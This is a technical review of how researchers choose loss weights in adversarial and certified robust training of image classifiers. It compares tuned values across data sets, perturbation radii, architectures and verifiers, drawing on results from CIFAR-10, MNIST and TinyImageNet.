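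Zhang and colleagues used weights of 1 and 6 for the rest of their experiments. Six is within the range they recommend but isn't among the ten values in the sensitivity test. When they trained a larger CIFAR-10 network with each weight, which one was more robust depended on the attack. Natural accuracy was 88.64% with a weight of 1 and 84.92% with a weight of 6. Under a 20-step PGD attack, the weight of 6 did better, with 56.61% accuracy against 49.14%. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the weight of 1 did better, with 84.03% against 81.24%. The Carlini–Wagner attack, as they ran it, lowered each network's accuracy by less than five points, so the network with the higher natural accuracy stayed ahead.

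Later papers mostly kept the TRADES weight at 6. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a faster form of adversarial training, uses 6 for TRADES in all its experiments and cites the original recommendation for CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (Yang, Kong and Kim, 2023) uses 6 for TRADES on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Fashion-MNIST. For its own method, ARoW, it uses weights of 3, 4, 3 and 6 on those data sets, respectively.

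These numbers aren't directly comparable, because ARoW multiplies the penalty by 2λ and then by one minus the probability that the network gives to the right class on the attacked image. At λ = 3, the effective multiplier is close to 6 for an image the network gets badly wrong and close to 0 for one it gets confidently right. Still, only one method's weight varied with the data set. Yang and colleagues also varied λ for TRADES and ARoW on CIFAR-10, and ARoW outperformed TRADES throughout, so the default doesn't explain their result on that data set.

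Independent evidence supports 6 as a default for TRADES specifically. *Robust Alignment* (2026) compares weights for several adversarial training methods and finds that robustness is highest at weights of around 6 to 8 for TRADES and a related method, MART, but between 1 and 3 for two others. The comparison leaves out natural accuracy, so a researcher who also cares about that would presumably choose a lower weight.

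### The default of one

The min-max objective from the start of this report has no visible weight, but one can be read into it. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018), in *On Adversarial Risk and Training*, write the objective as

natural loss + λ × (worst-case loss − natural loss)

where the bracket is the extra loss that perturbations cause. At λ = 1 the natural losses cancel and only the worst-case loss is left, which is the min-max problem. Everyone who trained on that problem had in effect chosen λ = 1, and Suggala and colleagues object that nothing singles this value out. The natural loss and the extra loss are different quantities, so there is no reason to expect the best balance at equal weights.

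They tested this on CIFAR-10, with a narrow version of a standard network and a radius of 0.03. The sum of the ordinary and adversarial errors was slightly lower at λ = 2 than at λ = 1. A slight gain on one small network isn't strong evidence for 2, but it is enough to show that 1 isn't special. At λ = 2, the formula can be rearranged as twice the worst-case loss minus the natural loss. The natural loss then has a negative weight, so the scale of possible weights extends past the point where training uses the worst-case loss alone.

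Suggala and colleagues also prove when the weight matters. If some classifier with the lowest possible natural error also gives a constant prediction within ε of every input, then minimising the objective gives a classifier with the lowest possible natural error whatever λ is, so there is no trade-off. If no such classifier exists, there is a threshold λ₀ above which every minimiser has a higher natural error than the lowest possible.

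The theorem doesn't give λ₀, but the striped example from Zhang and colleagues shows that it depends on the data. The classifier that follows the stripes makes errors only under perturbation, so its objective is λ. The constant classifier mislabels half the inputs even without perturbation, and perturbing them adds no errors, so its objective is 0.5. Of these two, the constant classifier has the lower objective once λ exceeds 0.5. If the rarer label covered only 20% of the inputs, and every point still lay within ε of the other label, the crossover would be at 0.2. Computing the threshold therefore requires knowing the data distribution.

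It is unclear whether the usual benchmarks have a threshold. Suggala and colleagues cite user studies which suggest that some CIFAR-10 images can change their true class at a radius of 0.1, about three times 8/255. They leave the question open for the radii that people normally use. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and a choice among all possible classifiers. Real networks are trained on limited data and can represent only some classifiers, so they can have a trade-off that isn't inherent in the task.

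They also bound the whole objective by the natural loss plus λ × ε × a measure of how steeply the network's output changes near the data. The weight λ and the radius ε appear only as a product, so doubling either has the same effect on the bound. This is only an upper bound, but it suggests that a weight can't be interpreted without its radius.

### Trading the weight for a radius

Distributionally robust optimisation takes a different starting point. Instead of letting an adversary move each image by up to ε, it lets the adversary replace the whole data distribution with any other one nearby, up to a total budget ρ:

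minimise over f the maximum, over all distributions Q within ρ of the data, of the average loss under Q

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi proposed training on this objective in 2017 because the min-max problem is hard to solve. Suggala and colleagues describe the objective as a slightly weaker notion of robustness.

The attraction is that a penalty appears by itself. If distance between distributions means the average cost of moving inputs, then duality turns the inner maximum into

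minimum over γ ≥ 0 of γρ + average of [ maximum over x′ of (loss at x′ − γ × cost of moving x to x′) ]

The adversary can now move an input any distance, but the objective subtracts γ times a measure of that distance. Each budget ρ has a matching penalty weight γ, so either can be worked out from the other.

However, that conversion depends on the network. Suppose the loss near an image rises linearly with slope s, and the penalty for moving the image by δ is γδ². The adversary maximises sδ − γδ², which gives δ = s/(2γ). If the budget ρ limits δ² to 0.01, then δ = 0.1 and γ = 5s, so a network with slope 2 needs γ = 10 and one with slope 4 needs γ = 20. Setting γ this way still requires an unknown radius, and the conversion from radius to penalty changes during training.

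Blanchet, Kang and Murthy (2019), in *Robust Wasserstein Profile Inference and Applications to Machine Learning*, give a statistical theory for choosing the radius. They set it just large enough to cover, with a chosen confidence, the error from a limited sample. For some regression and classification models, this yields a regularisation weight without trial and error. But this radius accounts for sampling error, not the strength of an attack. It shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, because a large sample is close to the true distribution, whereas an attacker who can change each pixel by 8/255 can still do so however many training images there are.

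In certified training, the benchmark sets the radius anyway. Taken literally, the robust formulation then minimises only the worst-case loss, which again means a weight of 1. And γ is the penalty for moving an input, not the weight on a robust loss, so even a correct γ wouldn't determine κ or α.

### Trading the weight for a tolerance

Constrained learning asks the user for something easier to think about than a weight. The user states how much natural loss is acceptable, say c, and training minimises the robust loss R subject to N ≤ c. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2021) developed this approach for adversarial training in *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning*. The usual algorithm alternates between two steps:

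1. Update the network to reduce R + ν(N − c), with the multiplier ν held fixed.
2. Raise ν if N is above c, and lower it if N is below c, but never below zero.

The multiplier ν is a penalty weight on the natural loss, and training finds its value. In the one-parameter example with a = 1, a tolerance of c = 0.25 leads to θ = 0.5 whatever the value of b. The multiplier ends at 1 when b = 1 and at 25 when b = 25, the reciprocal of the earlier λ = 0.04. Training therefore accounts for the factor a/b automatically, and this is the most convincing solution to the problem of units among the candidates in this section.

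It doesn't specify the tolerance c. The tolerance is in units of loss, and networks with the same loss can have different accuracies. A natural loss of 0.25 could come from a network that gives the right class a probability of 78% on every image and makes no errors, or from one that is correct and almost certain on 95% of images and has a loss of 5 on each of the others. A user who wants 85% natural accuracy therefore has to find the matching c by trial, much as they would a weight.

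The three imaginary networks also show that an algorithm that works through multipliers may fail to find the best network under a constraint. Under the tolerance N ≤ 0.7, network B is the best single choice. But R + νN is 1 for A, 0.6 + 0.6ν for B and ν for C, so B never has the lowest value. The algorithm would swing between A, which meets the tolerance, and C, which breaks it.

### Weights that adapt during training

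If the right weight depends on quantities that change during training, it seems natural to let the weight change too. *Gradient-Based Multi-Objective Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes several ways to do this for networks with more than one loss. Dynamic weight averaging sets each weight from the ratio of that loss's last two values, so a loss that is falling slowly counts for more. Multiplying a loss by 25 doesn't change this ratio, so the method solves the problem of units. But it aims to make the losses fall at similar rates, and nobody has a reason to want that for natural and robust loss. Another approach adjusts the weights to reduce the losses on validation data, but someone still has to decide how much each validation loss counts.

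An older rule, from *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity* (Fidel, Bitton and colleagues, 2020), deals with scale more directly. They measure a robustness penalty on a normally trained network and set the starting weight so that the weighted penalty equals the loss of random guessing. With ten classes that loss is log₂ 10, or 3.32, so a penalty of 0.5 gets a weight of 6.6. They then search nearby for the largest weight that doesn't hurt accuracy. In practice they train for one epoch, a single pass through the data, and reject a weight only if the network ends up no better than guessing. A weight could therefore lower natural accuracy by ten points and still pass.

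*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) adjusts λ at every training step, starting from a base value of 0.01, to keep the two terms at roughly the same size. Fixed weights had cost one to two points of test accuracy. In the one-parameter example, a strict version of this rule can push θ to an extreme. The terms N and λR are equal when λ = N/R. With a = b = 1 and θ = 0.4, that gives λ = 0.16/0.36 = 0.44, and the best θ for this weight is 0.31. N/R is lower there, so λ falls again, and θ drifts to 0. From θ = 0.6, it drifts to 1. A rule tied to a base value on a real network may well be stable, but matching the sizes of two losses doesn't guarantee a good compromise between them.

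Some recent methods are adaptive in other respects but still require the researcher to choose the weight. *AdaGAT* (2025) trains a second network to guide the first and sets λ = 2.5 after testing 1, 2, 2.5 and 3. *Standard-Deviation-Inspired Regularization for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2024) tests values from 1 to 5 and uses 3 because it "maintains a good balance" between the two accuracies. Choosing the weight this way is reasonable, but it relies on judgement about one table of results.

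Work on multi-objective optimisation outside robust training explains why the choice of weight is unlikely to be fully automated. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) starts from an algorithm that looks for updates that improve all objectives together. It stops at a Pareto-critical point, where no small step improves every objective. A trade-off curve consists of such points, and the algorithm has no criterion for choosing among them, so the paper reintroduces user-specified weights.

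The recent robust-training comparisons mentioned here measure accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is missing from them, which matters because a weight that does well against attacks can leave a network that verifiers can't certify. The clearest certified result is from an older method, AdvIBP, which Fan and Li published in 2021. It combines the adversarial and IBP losses with a specialised optimiser instead of a tuned weight. These are its results on CIFAR-10 next to those of MTL-IBP with a tuned α, as De Palma and colleagues report them, in per cent:

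| Radius | AdvIBP: natural | AdvIBP: certified | MTL-IBP: natural | MTL-IBP: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 59.39 | 48.34 | 80.11 | 63.24 |
| 8/255 | 47.14 | 33.43 | 53.35 | 35.44 |

De Palma and colleagues take this as confirmation that a well-tuned weighted sum beats a specialised optimiser. The gap at 2/255 is large, but we can't tell from the comparison with AdvIBP how much of it comes from the weighting, because the two methods also differ in initialisation and regularisation. Another pair of results suggests that these differences matter a great deal. Fan and Li also ran a plain weighted sum with α = 0.5 at 8/255, and IBP certified 26.22% of images. De Palma and colleagues ran the same formula with the same α and got 34.61%, about eight points more.

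### Matching the true worst case

Another candidate, specific to certified training, is the α at which the mixture of adversarial and verified losses equals the true worst-case loss on average. Such an α should exist because the adversarial loss is too low and the verified loss is too high. Training on the most accurate estimate of the worst-case loss sounds like a good principle, and several earlier papers assumed it.

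De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, training on 80% of the training images and keeping the other 20% for validation. For CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and SABR, they tried coefficients of 0.001, 0.003, 0.007, 0.01 and 0.03 at radius 2/255, and 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 at 8/255. They could not compute the true worst-case loss, so they ran branch and bound for 15 seconds on each competing class and used the resulting bound instead. They compared each training loss with that bound on 100 validation images.

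The coefficient that gave the most accurate loss did not generally give the best network. At 2/255, the better networks came from losses that overestimated the branch-and-bound loss, and at 8/255 they came from losses that underestimated it. The 2/255 result is firmer because the branch-and-bound loss is never below the true worst case, so a training loss that exceeds it on average must also exceed the true worst case on average. At 8/255, a training loss below the branch-and-bound loss could be above or below the true worst case.

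A likely reason is that the training loss changes the network as well as measuring it. A larger α pushes the network towards weights that make IBP bounds tighter, which makes it easier to certify afterwards. An exaggerated loss can therefore help certification even though it is a poor estimate.

The study is small, with one data set, five coefficients per radius and 100 images for the branch-and-bound figures. Its test of whether theory can supply a weight also required choosing one, because it had to define the "best" α. It chose the α with the lowest sum of the natural loss and the branch-and-bound loss, which weights the two equally. A researcher who counted the branch-and-bound loss twice might pick a different α from the same networks.

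### When the user states what they want

None of this rules out a principled value for a particular user. The best argument for one is roughly that the factor a/b is unknown but measurable, and the user's preference is unknown only because nobody has asked. On this argument, once the user says what the network is for, the value can be found by measurement.

One way to state a preference is to say how often attacks happen. If a share q of inputs comes from an attacker, the expected error is

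(1 − q) × natural error + q × robust error = natural error + q × boundary error

The weight on the boundary error is q, which needs no tuning. It can't exceed 1, even if the user considers errors under attack worse than ordinary ones, because the robust error already includes the natural error. So the weight of 6 in TRADES can't be read as a preference about errors. Most of it must compensate for the scale of the loss that replaced the boundary error.

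We can work this out for the CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues, taking accuracy under their PGD attack as the robust accuracy. The smallest of the ten weights they tried, 0.1, gives the lowest expected error whenever attackers supply less than about 13% of inputs. The largest, 5, does so only when attackers supply more than roughly three quarters. If an error under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, these thresholds drop to about 1.5% and 23%. Few image classifiers are likely to receive as many attacks as three quarters of their inputs, so the usual settings make sense mainly for users who consider attacks very harmful or want to study robustness for its own sake.

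The other way is to state a requirement, such as the most robustness possible with natural accuracy of at least 85%. On the same CIFAR-10 networks, this requirement leads to a weight of 2, which gives 85.22% natural accuracy, while a weight of 3 gives only 83.82%. This is a valid way to derive a weight, and the objections above do not refute it.

This method requires the researcher to train networks across a range of weights and test each one on held-out images. The sample has to be large enough. With 10,000 images, an accuracy near 85% has a standard error of about 0.36 points, so the network at 85.22% might not meet the requirement. For certified accuracy, the researcher also has to fix the verifier and its time limit, because both affect which weight gives the best result. Training also has to give about the same result when repeated with the same weight.

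The weight selected this way is specific to that accuracy requirement and that task. On MNIST, the same 85% natural accuracy requirement excludes none of the ten networks, since all are above 99%. The user would then choose the most robust network, but the weights of 4 and 5 tie.

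## How the best weight changes with data set, radius, network and verifier

Three research groups have tuned MTL-IBP, which takes a weighted average of the adversarial and verified losses, on the usual benchmarks. Their values of α, the weight on the verified loss, range from 0.001 to 0.5, so a value copied from one benchmark to another could be wrong by a factor of several hundred. Most of this variation is related to the perturbation radius, mainly because the radius affects what a verifier can prove after training.

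### The tuned values

Mao and colleagues selected these settings for CNN7, with L1 coefficients in millionths:

| Task | MTL-IBP: α | MTL-IBP: w | MTL-IBP: w × α | SABR: τ | L1: MTL-IBP | L1: SABR | L1: IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.7 | 0.014 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
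| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.035 | 0.4 | 50 | 10 | 10 |

Here w is the weight on the whole robust loss relative to the natural loss, so w × α is the verified loss's share of the total. Both w and α increase at larger radii.

The search produced part of this pattern. Mao and colleagues tried α = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05 for the three tasks with small radii, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 for the other two, so the chosen values had to differ by at least a factor of eight between the two groups, regardless of how the networks performed. Mao and colleagues mostly took τ from earlier papers and raised it in steps of 0.1 only when they saw a large certifiability gap.

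The other two groups searched differently, which makes their values a useful check. For MTL-IBP's α:

| Task | De Palma and colleagues | Mao and colleagues | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.5 | |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.001 to 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.216 to 0.5 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

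De Palma and colleagues first chose an order of magnitude for α by hand and then refined it. Kaulen and colleagues let an optimiser pick anything from 0.001 to 0.5 on every task, and some of its choices sit at those limits. They list a few settings per method, ordered here from the network with the highest natural accuracy to the one with the highest certified accuracy:

| Coefficient | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
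|---|---|---|---|
| SABR: τ | 0.012, 0.012, 0.029 | 0.305, 0.336, 0.5 | 0.001, 0.001, 0.002 |
| IBP: final κ | 0.89, 0.51, 0.18 | 0.72, 0.50, 0.46 | 0.93, 0.88, 0.87 |
| CROWN-IBP: final κ | 0.96, 0.89, 0.63 | 0.84, 0.47, 0.56 | 0.96, 0.85, 0.76 |
| CROWN-IBP: final β | 0.87, 1, 1 | 0.06, 0.01, 0 | 0.75, 0.63, 0.69 |
| MTL-IBP: L1, in millionths | 1.1, 1.1, 1.4 | 0.21, 0.14, 0.36 | 7.2, 7.3 |

Kaulen and colleagues require κ never to rise during training and search over its final value as a fraction of its starting value. Several of the final values they list exceed the starting values, which makes sense only if the listed values are those fractions. The κ rows in the table therefore give the final value as the starting value multiplied by the listed fraction.

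### Radius against data set

CIFAR-10 shows the effect of radius most clearly, because the images and the network stay the same while the radius increases from 2/255 to 8/255. With this increase, α rises 50-fold for Mao and colleagues, 125-fold for De Palma and colleagues, and about 100-fold to 500-fold for Kaulen and colleagues, who used the same range for both radii.

Changing the data set while keeping the radius small has a much weaker effect. Between CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and TinyImageNet at 1/255, α changes fivefold in one study, 2.5-fold in another and at most twofold in the third. The fivefold change was the largest possible with the three values Mao and colleagues considered, and the twofold change might have been larger if Kaulen and colleagues had allowed α below 0.001. Even so, much of the apparent effect of the data set comes from the radius. These comparisons include TinyImageNet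 only at 1/255, so a researcher who compared it with CIFAR-10 at 8/255 would see α differ by a factor of ten or more and could easily attribute the difference to the data set.

This favours a rule of thumb in which α is near 0.5 for large radii (0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10), with 0.01 or less as a first guess elsewhere. What counts as large depends on the data set, because black-and-white digits stay distinguishable under larger perturbations than CIFAR-10 images do. A radius of 0.1 on MNIST is 25.5/255, about three times the large CIFAR-10 radius, but its tuned α is only 0.01 or 0.02.

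MNIST at radius 0.3 fits its regime less well than the shared α of 0.5 suggests, because a much smaller α gave similar results. De Palma and colleagues used α = 0.08 and reached 98.80% natural and 93.62% certified accuracy, while Mao and colleagues used 0.5 and reached 98.74% and 93.90%. The 0.28-point difference in certified accuracy is not much larger than the 0.21-point standard deviation between repeated runs. However, De Palma and colleagues also trained at a radius of 0.4 instead of 0.3, which raises the verified loss and may partly compensate for the smaller α.

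SABR's values of τ are hard to compare across test radii without accounting for the training radius. On MNIST, τ doubles from 0.4 at a test radius of 0.1 to 0.8 at 0.3, but the box that goes through IBP extends 80% of the test radius both times. This is because Mao and colleagues trained at 0.2 for the test at 0.1 and at 0.3 for the test at 0.3, so the box extends 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 in the first case and 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 in the second. On CIFAR-10, the box still grows relative to the test radius, from 15% at the smaller radius to 70% at the larger.

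The L1 coefficient does not follow the radius. It is highest on TinyImageNet in both searches, probably in part because TinyImageNet has only 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues raised the coefficient until training and validation performance roughly matched. At 8/255 they needed no L1 penalty, perhaps because the verified loss already regularizes the network enough.

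The final κ of plain IBP varies more along one trade-off curve, from 0.89 to 0.18 on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, than between the two CIFAR-10 radii, so the user's preference matters more than the radius here. TinyImageNet is unusual in that its values are around 0.9, which means IBP does best there with most of the weight on the natural loss. TinyImageNet also has the smallest radius, so these results can't separate the effect of the images from that of the radius.

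### Why a larger radius needs a larger weight

IBP's boxes grow with both radius and depth. For example, suppose a layer replaces two numbers with their sum and their difference, and the network applies it twice. The second layer adds x1 + x2 to x1 − x2 and gets 2x1. If both inputs range from −ε to ε, 2x1 ranges from −2ε to 2ε. IBP treats the sum and the difference as independent, so it adds two ranges of ±2ε and gets ±4ε. Each further pair of layers doubles the true range and quadruples IBP's, so after six layers the true range is ±8ε and IBP's is ±64ε.

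Suppose the margin of the correct class is 1 plus this output. The lowest true margin is 1 − 8ε, while IBP's lower bound is 1 − 64ε. At ε = 0.01, these are 0.92 and 0.36, so IBP certifies the image. At ε = 0.04, they are 0.68 and −1.56, so IBP fails to certify it even though the network is still robust.

A wider interval for a ReLU's input is also more likely to include zero. The bounds then don't determine whether the ReLU is active, and branch and bound may have to split it.

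Training can deal with loose bounds in two ways. A large α restricts the network until IBP's bounds are tight, which costs natural accuracy. A small α leaves the network freer, but then something better than IBP has to do the certifying. Mao and colleagues certified their networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with three verifiers, the last of which, MN-BaB, uses branch and bound. In per cent:

| Training method | IBP | CROWN-IBP | MN-BaB | Withstands attack |
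|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22 | 54.57 | 55.99 | 56.10 |
| SABR, τ = 0.1 | 12.12 | 44.79 | 63.61 | 65.56 |
| MTL-IBP, α = 0.01 | 0.62 | 23.31 | 64.41 | 67.69 |

The MTL-IBP network is the best of the three when judged by MN-BaB but nearly worthless when judged by IBP. Plain IBP training is MTL-IBP with α = 1, so a researcher who had only IBP for certification would prefer α = 1 to α = 0.01 for the same images, radius and network. De Palma and colleagues expect that, in general, the less precise the verifier, the larger the best α.

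Counts of undecided ReLUs help explain how MN-BaB manages this. CNN7 has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10. IBP's bounds leave about 2,900 of them (1.26%) undecided in the IBP-trained network and about 7,900 (3.42%) in the MTL-IBP one. When Mao and colleagues sampled inputs from the box, only about 3,500 (1.53%) of the MTL-IBP network's ReLUs switched. Sampling can miss some that switch, but a large part of the other 4,400 probably never do, and tighter bounds can settle those without any splitting.

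An incomplete verifier is sometimes enough. De Palma and colleagues report that, for their MTL-IBP network on TinyImageNet, IBP certifies 0.11% of images, CROWN (with IBP as a fallback) certifies 23.65%, and branch and bound certifies 26.09%. Most of the gain over IBP comes from CROWN's linear bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, however, branch and bound adds 12 points to CROWN's 51.35%.

On MNIST at radius 0.1, a small α is enough to make the network verifiable because the two losses hardly conflict. IBP alone certifies 96.67% of images for De Palma and colleagues' network with α = 0.01, and branch and bound only raises this to 98.38%. The tuned α is also small on CIFAR-10, but for a different reason, and a rule that chooses α by regime doesn't capture this difference.

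### Why verifiers recover less at large radii

At 8/255, branch and bound adds only 0.8 points to the accuracy that IBP certifies for De Palma and colleagues' MTL-IBP network. This is weak evidence that branch and bound can't add more at this radius, because they trained the network with α = 0.5, which already makes IBP's bounds tight. To test this, we need networks that depend on a strong verifier at both radii.

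COLT and IBP-R, two older methods of this kind, modify adversarial training to make networks somewhat easier to verify and rely on the verifier for the rest. In the results De Palma and colleagues collected, COLT certifies 60.5% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255 and IBP-R 62.03%, against 56.18% for plain IBP. At 8/255, they certify 27.50% and 27.55%, against 34.97% for IBP. The architectures and verifiers differ between papers, but those differences can't easily explain a swing of more than ten percentage points in each method's margin over IBP.

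Kaulen and colleagues' MTL-IBP networks are consistent with this. At radius 8/255, the network with α = 0.216 has 32.55% certified accuracy, and the one with α = 0.488 has 35.74%. The lower α isn't a bad choice, since it raises natural accuracy by seven points, but complete verification doesn't recover the certified accuracy it loses.

Boxes four times as wide leave more ReLUs undecided, and the number of cases that branch and bound must check can grow exponentially with the number of undecided ReLUs. With too many of them, branch and bound runs out of time on robust images, and the only remedy is to train a network with fewer undecided ReLUs, which requires a larger α.

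The same account would explain why β, the share of CROWN-IBP's bounds in CROWN-IBP training, ends near 1 at 2/255 and near 0 at 8/255 in Kaulen and colleagues' search. De Palma and colleagues note that at larger radii CROWN's bounds don't improve on IBP's for networks trained this way, so using the tighter verifier helps little there. Mao and colleagues kept β at 1 on both tasks, and at 8/255 their CROWN-IBP network certified fewer images than their plain IBP one. TinyImageNet partly breaks the pattern, since it has the smallest radius but a β between 0.63 and 0.75.

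The choice of complete verifier seems to matter little. Mao and colleagues ran MN-BaB and OVAL, the framework De Palma and colleagues use, on the same CIFAR-10 networks. The two gave different results on 15 of 10,000 images at 2/255 and on 9 at 8/255. The time limit also seems to matter little, since Kaulen and colleagues got nearly the same trade-off curves on CIFAR-10 after cutting it from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image.

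Replacing a complete verifier with an incomplete one is riskier, especially at small radii. Kaulen and colleagues ranked the networks on each trade-off curve by CROWN-certified accuracy and by accuracy certified with a complete verifier, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 1 means perfect agreement. At 8/255, the correlation was between 0.84 and 1 for the four methods. At 2/255, it was between 0.67 and 0.85 for three of them and only 0.33 for MTL-IBP. The 0.33 is very uncertain because it comes from ten networks with similar accuracies. Still, someone who tunes α at 2/255 with an incomplete verifier may well pick the wrong value for the final evaluation.

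### The size of the loss predicts the opposite

Mao and colleagues ended up with a larger α at radius 8/255 (0.5) than at 2/255 (0.01), although loss size alone would suggest a smaller one. For a fixed network, a larger radius means a larger verified loss. Once IBP's margin is far below zero, the loss is close to the negative of the margin, so a box four times as wide gives roughly four times the loss. To keep the verified loss's contribution the same, α would have to fall to a quarter of its value, from 0.01 to 0.0025, which is 200 times smaller than the 0.5 they used.

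The argument's first mistake is to hold the network fixed, because the training method can change whether the verified loss rises or falls with the radius. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, measured the IBP loss of CIFAR-10 networks trained only on attacks. The loss rose with the training radius when they used a single-step attack, as the argument implies, but fell when they used PGD attacks of five or ten steps. Stronger attacks produce networks that behave more like linear functions around each image, and IBP's bounds are tighter on such networks.

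Keeping the penalty's contribution constant across radii is also the wrong aim. At 8/255, training has to make the network itself easy to verify, which requires a larger contribution from the penalty than at 2/255.

### Propagation tightness

Mao and colleagues measured this restriction of the network directly. They replaced the network around each image with a linear one, then divided the width of the best possible output range by the width of IBP's range. This ratio, called propagation tightness, is 1 when IBP is exact and close to 0 when its boxes are far too wide. The six-layer example has a tightness of 8/64, or 0.125. High tightness also indicates strong regularisation, because a network reaches it only when its parameters are strongly constrained.

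For MNIST at 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at 2/255, networks with lower tightness always had higher certified accuracy, and the best ones had a tightness close to 0. For MNIST at 0.3 and CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tightness was much higher overall and this pattern no longer held. Some networks with similar tightness had quite different certified accuracy, and the loosest network wasn't necessarily the best.

The account above predicts this result at small radii. The evidence is weaker than a sweep over α would provide, because the networks were trained with methods that differ in more than the amount of regularisation. At large radii, Mao and colleagues conclude that careless reductions in regularisation can hurt certified accuracy. This doesn't establish how much regularisation is right, and for α it implies only that very small values are risky.

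### How sharp the optimum is

De Palma and colleagues had already varied α directly in their 2023 paper, training CNN7 on CIFAR-10 with MTL-IBP, CC-IBP and Exp-IBP over a range of α at both radii. They certified the first 1,000 test images with IBP, CROWN and branch and bound. At 2/255, the accuracy certified by IBP kept rising with α, while under the stronger verifiers it could rise and then fall, so the best α depended on the verifier. With 1,000 images, a certified accuracy near 63% has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, so the curves give only an approximate range for the best α.

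Their separate validation study, which used held-out training images, gives firmer numbers. The lowest sum of natural loss and branch-and-bound loss came at these values:

- CC-IBP: α = 0.01 at 2/255 and 0.5 at 8/255
- MTL-IBP: α = 0.007 and 0.3
- SABR: τ = 0.01 and 0.4

All three coefficients rise by a factor of 40 to 50, although their formulas differ. The candidates again came from a separate list for each radius, but five of the six best values had worse candidates on both sides, so the range of the list did not limit them. The sixth, MTL-IBP's 0.3, was the lowest candidate, so the best value could be lower.

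They then retrained with some of these coefficients on the full training set and measured test accuracy, in per cent:

| Radius | Method | Coefficient | Natural | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.003 | 81.93 | 61.12 |
| 2/255 | CC-IBP | 0.01 | 79.95 | 63.70 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.003 | 79.86 | 62.43 |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 0.007 | 79.26 | 63.33 |
| 2/255 | SABR | 0.003 | 81.48 | 60.01 |
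| 2/255 | SABR | 0.01 | 79.69 | 63.33 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.5 | 53.62 | 35.11 |
| 8/255 | CC-IBP | 0.7 | 51.45 | 35.29 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.4 | 57.23 | 33.47 |
| 8/255 | SABR | 0.7 | 51.95 | 35.01 |

At 2/255, missing the best value by a factor of two or three lowers certified accuracy by one to three points and raises natural accuracy by up to two points. The loss is small compared with a 50-fold shift in the best value. At 8/255, raising SABR's τ from 0.4 to 0.7 gains 1.5 points of certified accuracy and loses 5.3 points of natural accuracy. A researcher who cares only about certified accuracy would choose 0.7, while one who adds the two accuracies would choose 0.4. The tuned value at this radius therefore depends as much on the researcher's priorities as on CIFAR-10.

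### The network

Nearly all of these values come from one architecture. The six-layer example suggests that depth should matter, since IBP's range is eight times too wide after six layers but only four times too wide after four. A shallower network should therefore lose less when training weights IBP's bounds heavily.

*On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* also supports this, though it uses Exp-IBP to improve accuracy under attack instead of certified accuracy. It finds that the method does relatively better on shallower networks and with longer training. In such settings, pure IBP training (α = 1) even beat ten-step PGD training against attacks on CIFAR-10 at large radii, which is surprising because IBP training is usually thought to sacrifice robustness to attacks for verifiability. These results show that how much a large weight hurts depends on the network, but they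 don't show how far the best α for certified accuracy moves with depth.

Mao and colleagues also took settings tuned on CNN7 and reused them on CNN5, a smaller network with five layers. Judging by the accuracies, this test was on MNIST at radius 0.3. Certified accuracy was 92.88% for IBP, 92.62% for SABR and 92.49% for MTL-IBP, each about one point below CNN7, so the settings still worked on the smaller network. CNN5 was not tuned separately, so the drop could come from the reused settings or from the smaller network. MNIST at 0.3 is also an easy test for reused settings, because α = 0.08 and α = 0.5 gave nearly the same result there.

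### Whether a tuned weight transfers

The CNN5 runs come closest to a transfer experiment in these studies. All three groups tuned their weights on each task separately, so the claim that a weight tuned on one data set does badly on another is inferred from the differences between the best weights.

That is weaker evidence than a direct test, because two optimal weights can be far apart while accuracy barely changes between them. In that case, using the borrowed weight would do no harm. This looks true of MNIST at a radius of 0.3, but it clearly isn't true of natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

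The optima are also uncertain. Repeated runs of MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 vary in certified accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.37 points, so which of two neighbouring values of α looks better can be due to chance. The uncertainty can be far larger on TinyImageNet, where the three groups settled on 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 with the same images, radius and architecture. That spread is as wide as the one Mao and colleagues found between radii on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues' networks, trained with 0.001, were the best of the three on both accuracies. They attribute this mainly to the smaller α together with larger radii for training and for the attack, so 0.001 might do worse with the other groups' radii. Since α can vary this much on one data set, a fivefold difference between two data sets is weak evidence that the data caused it.

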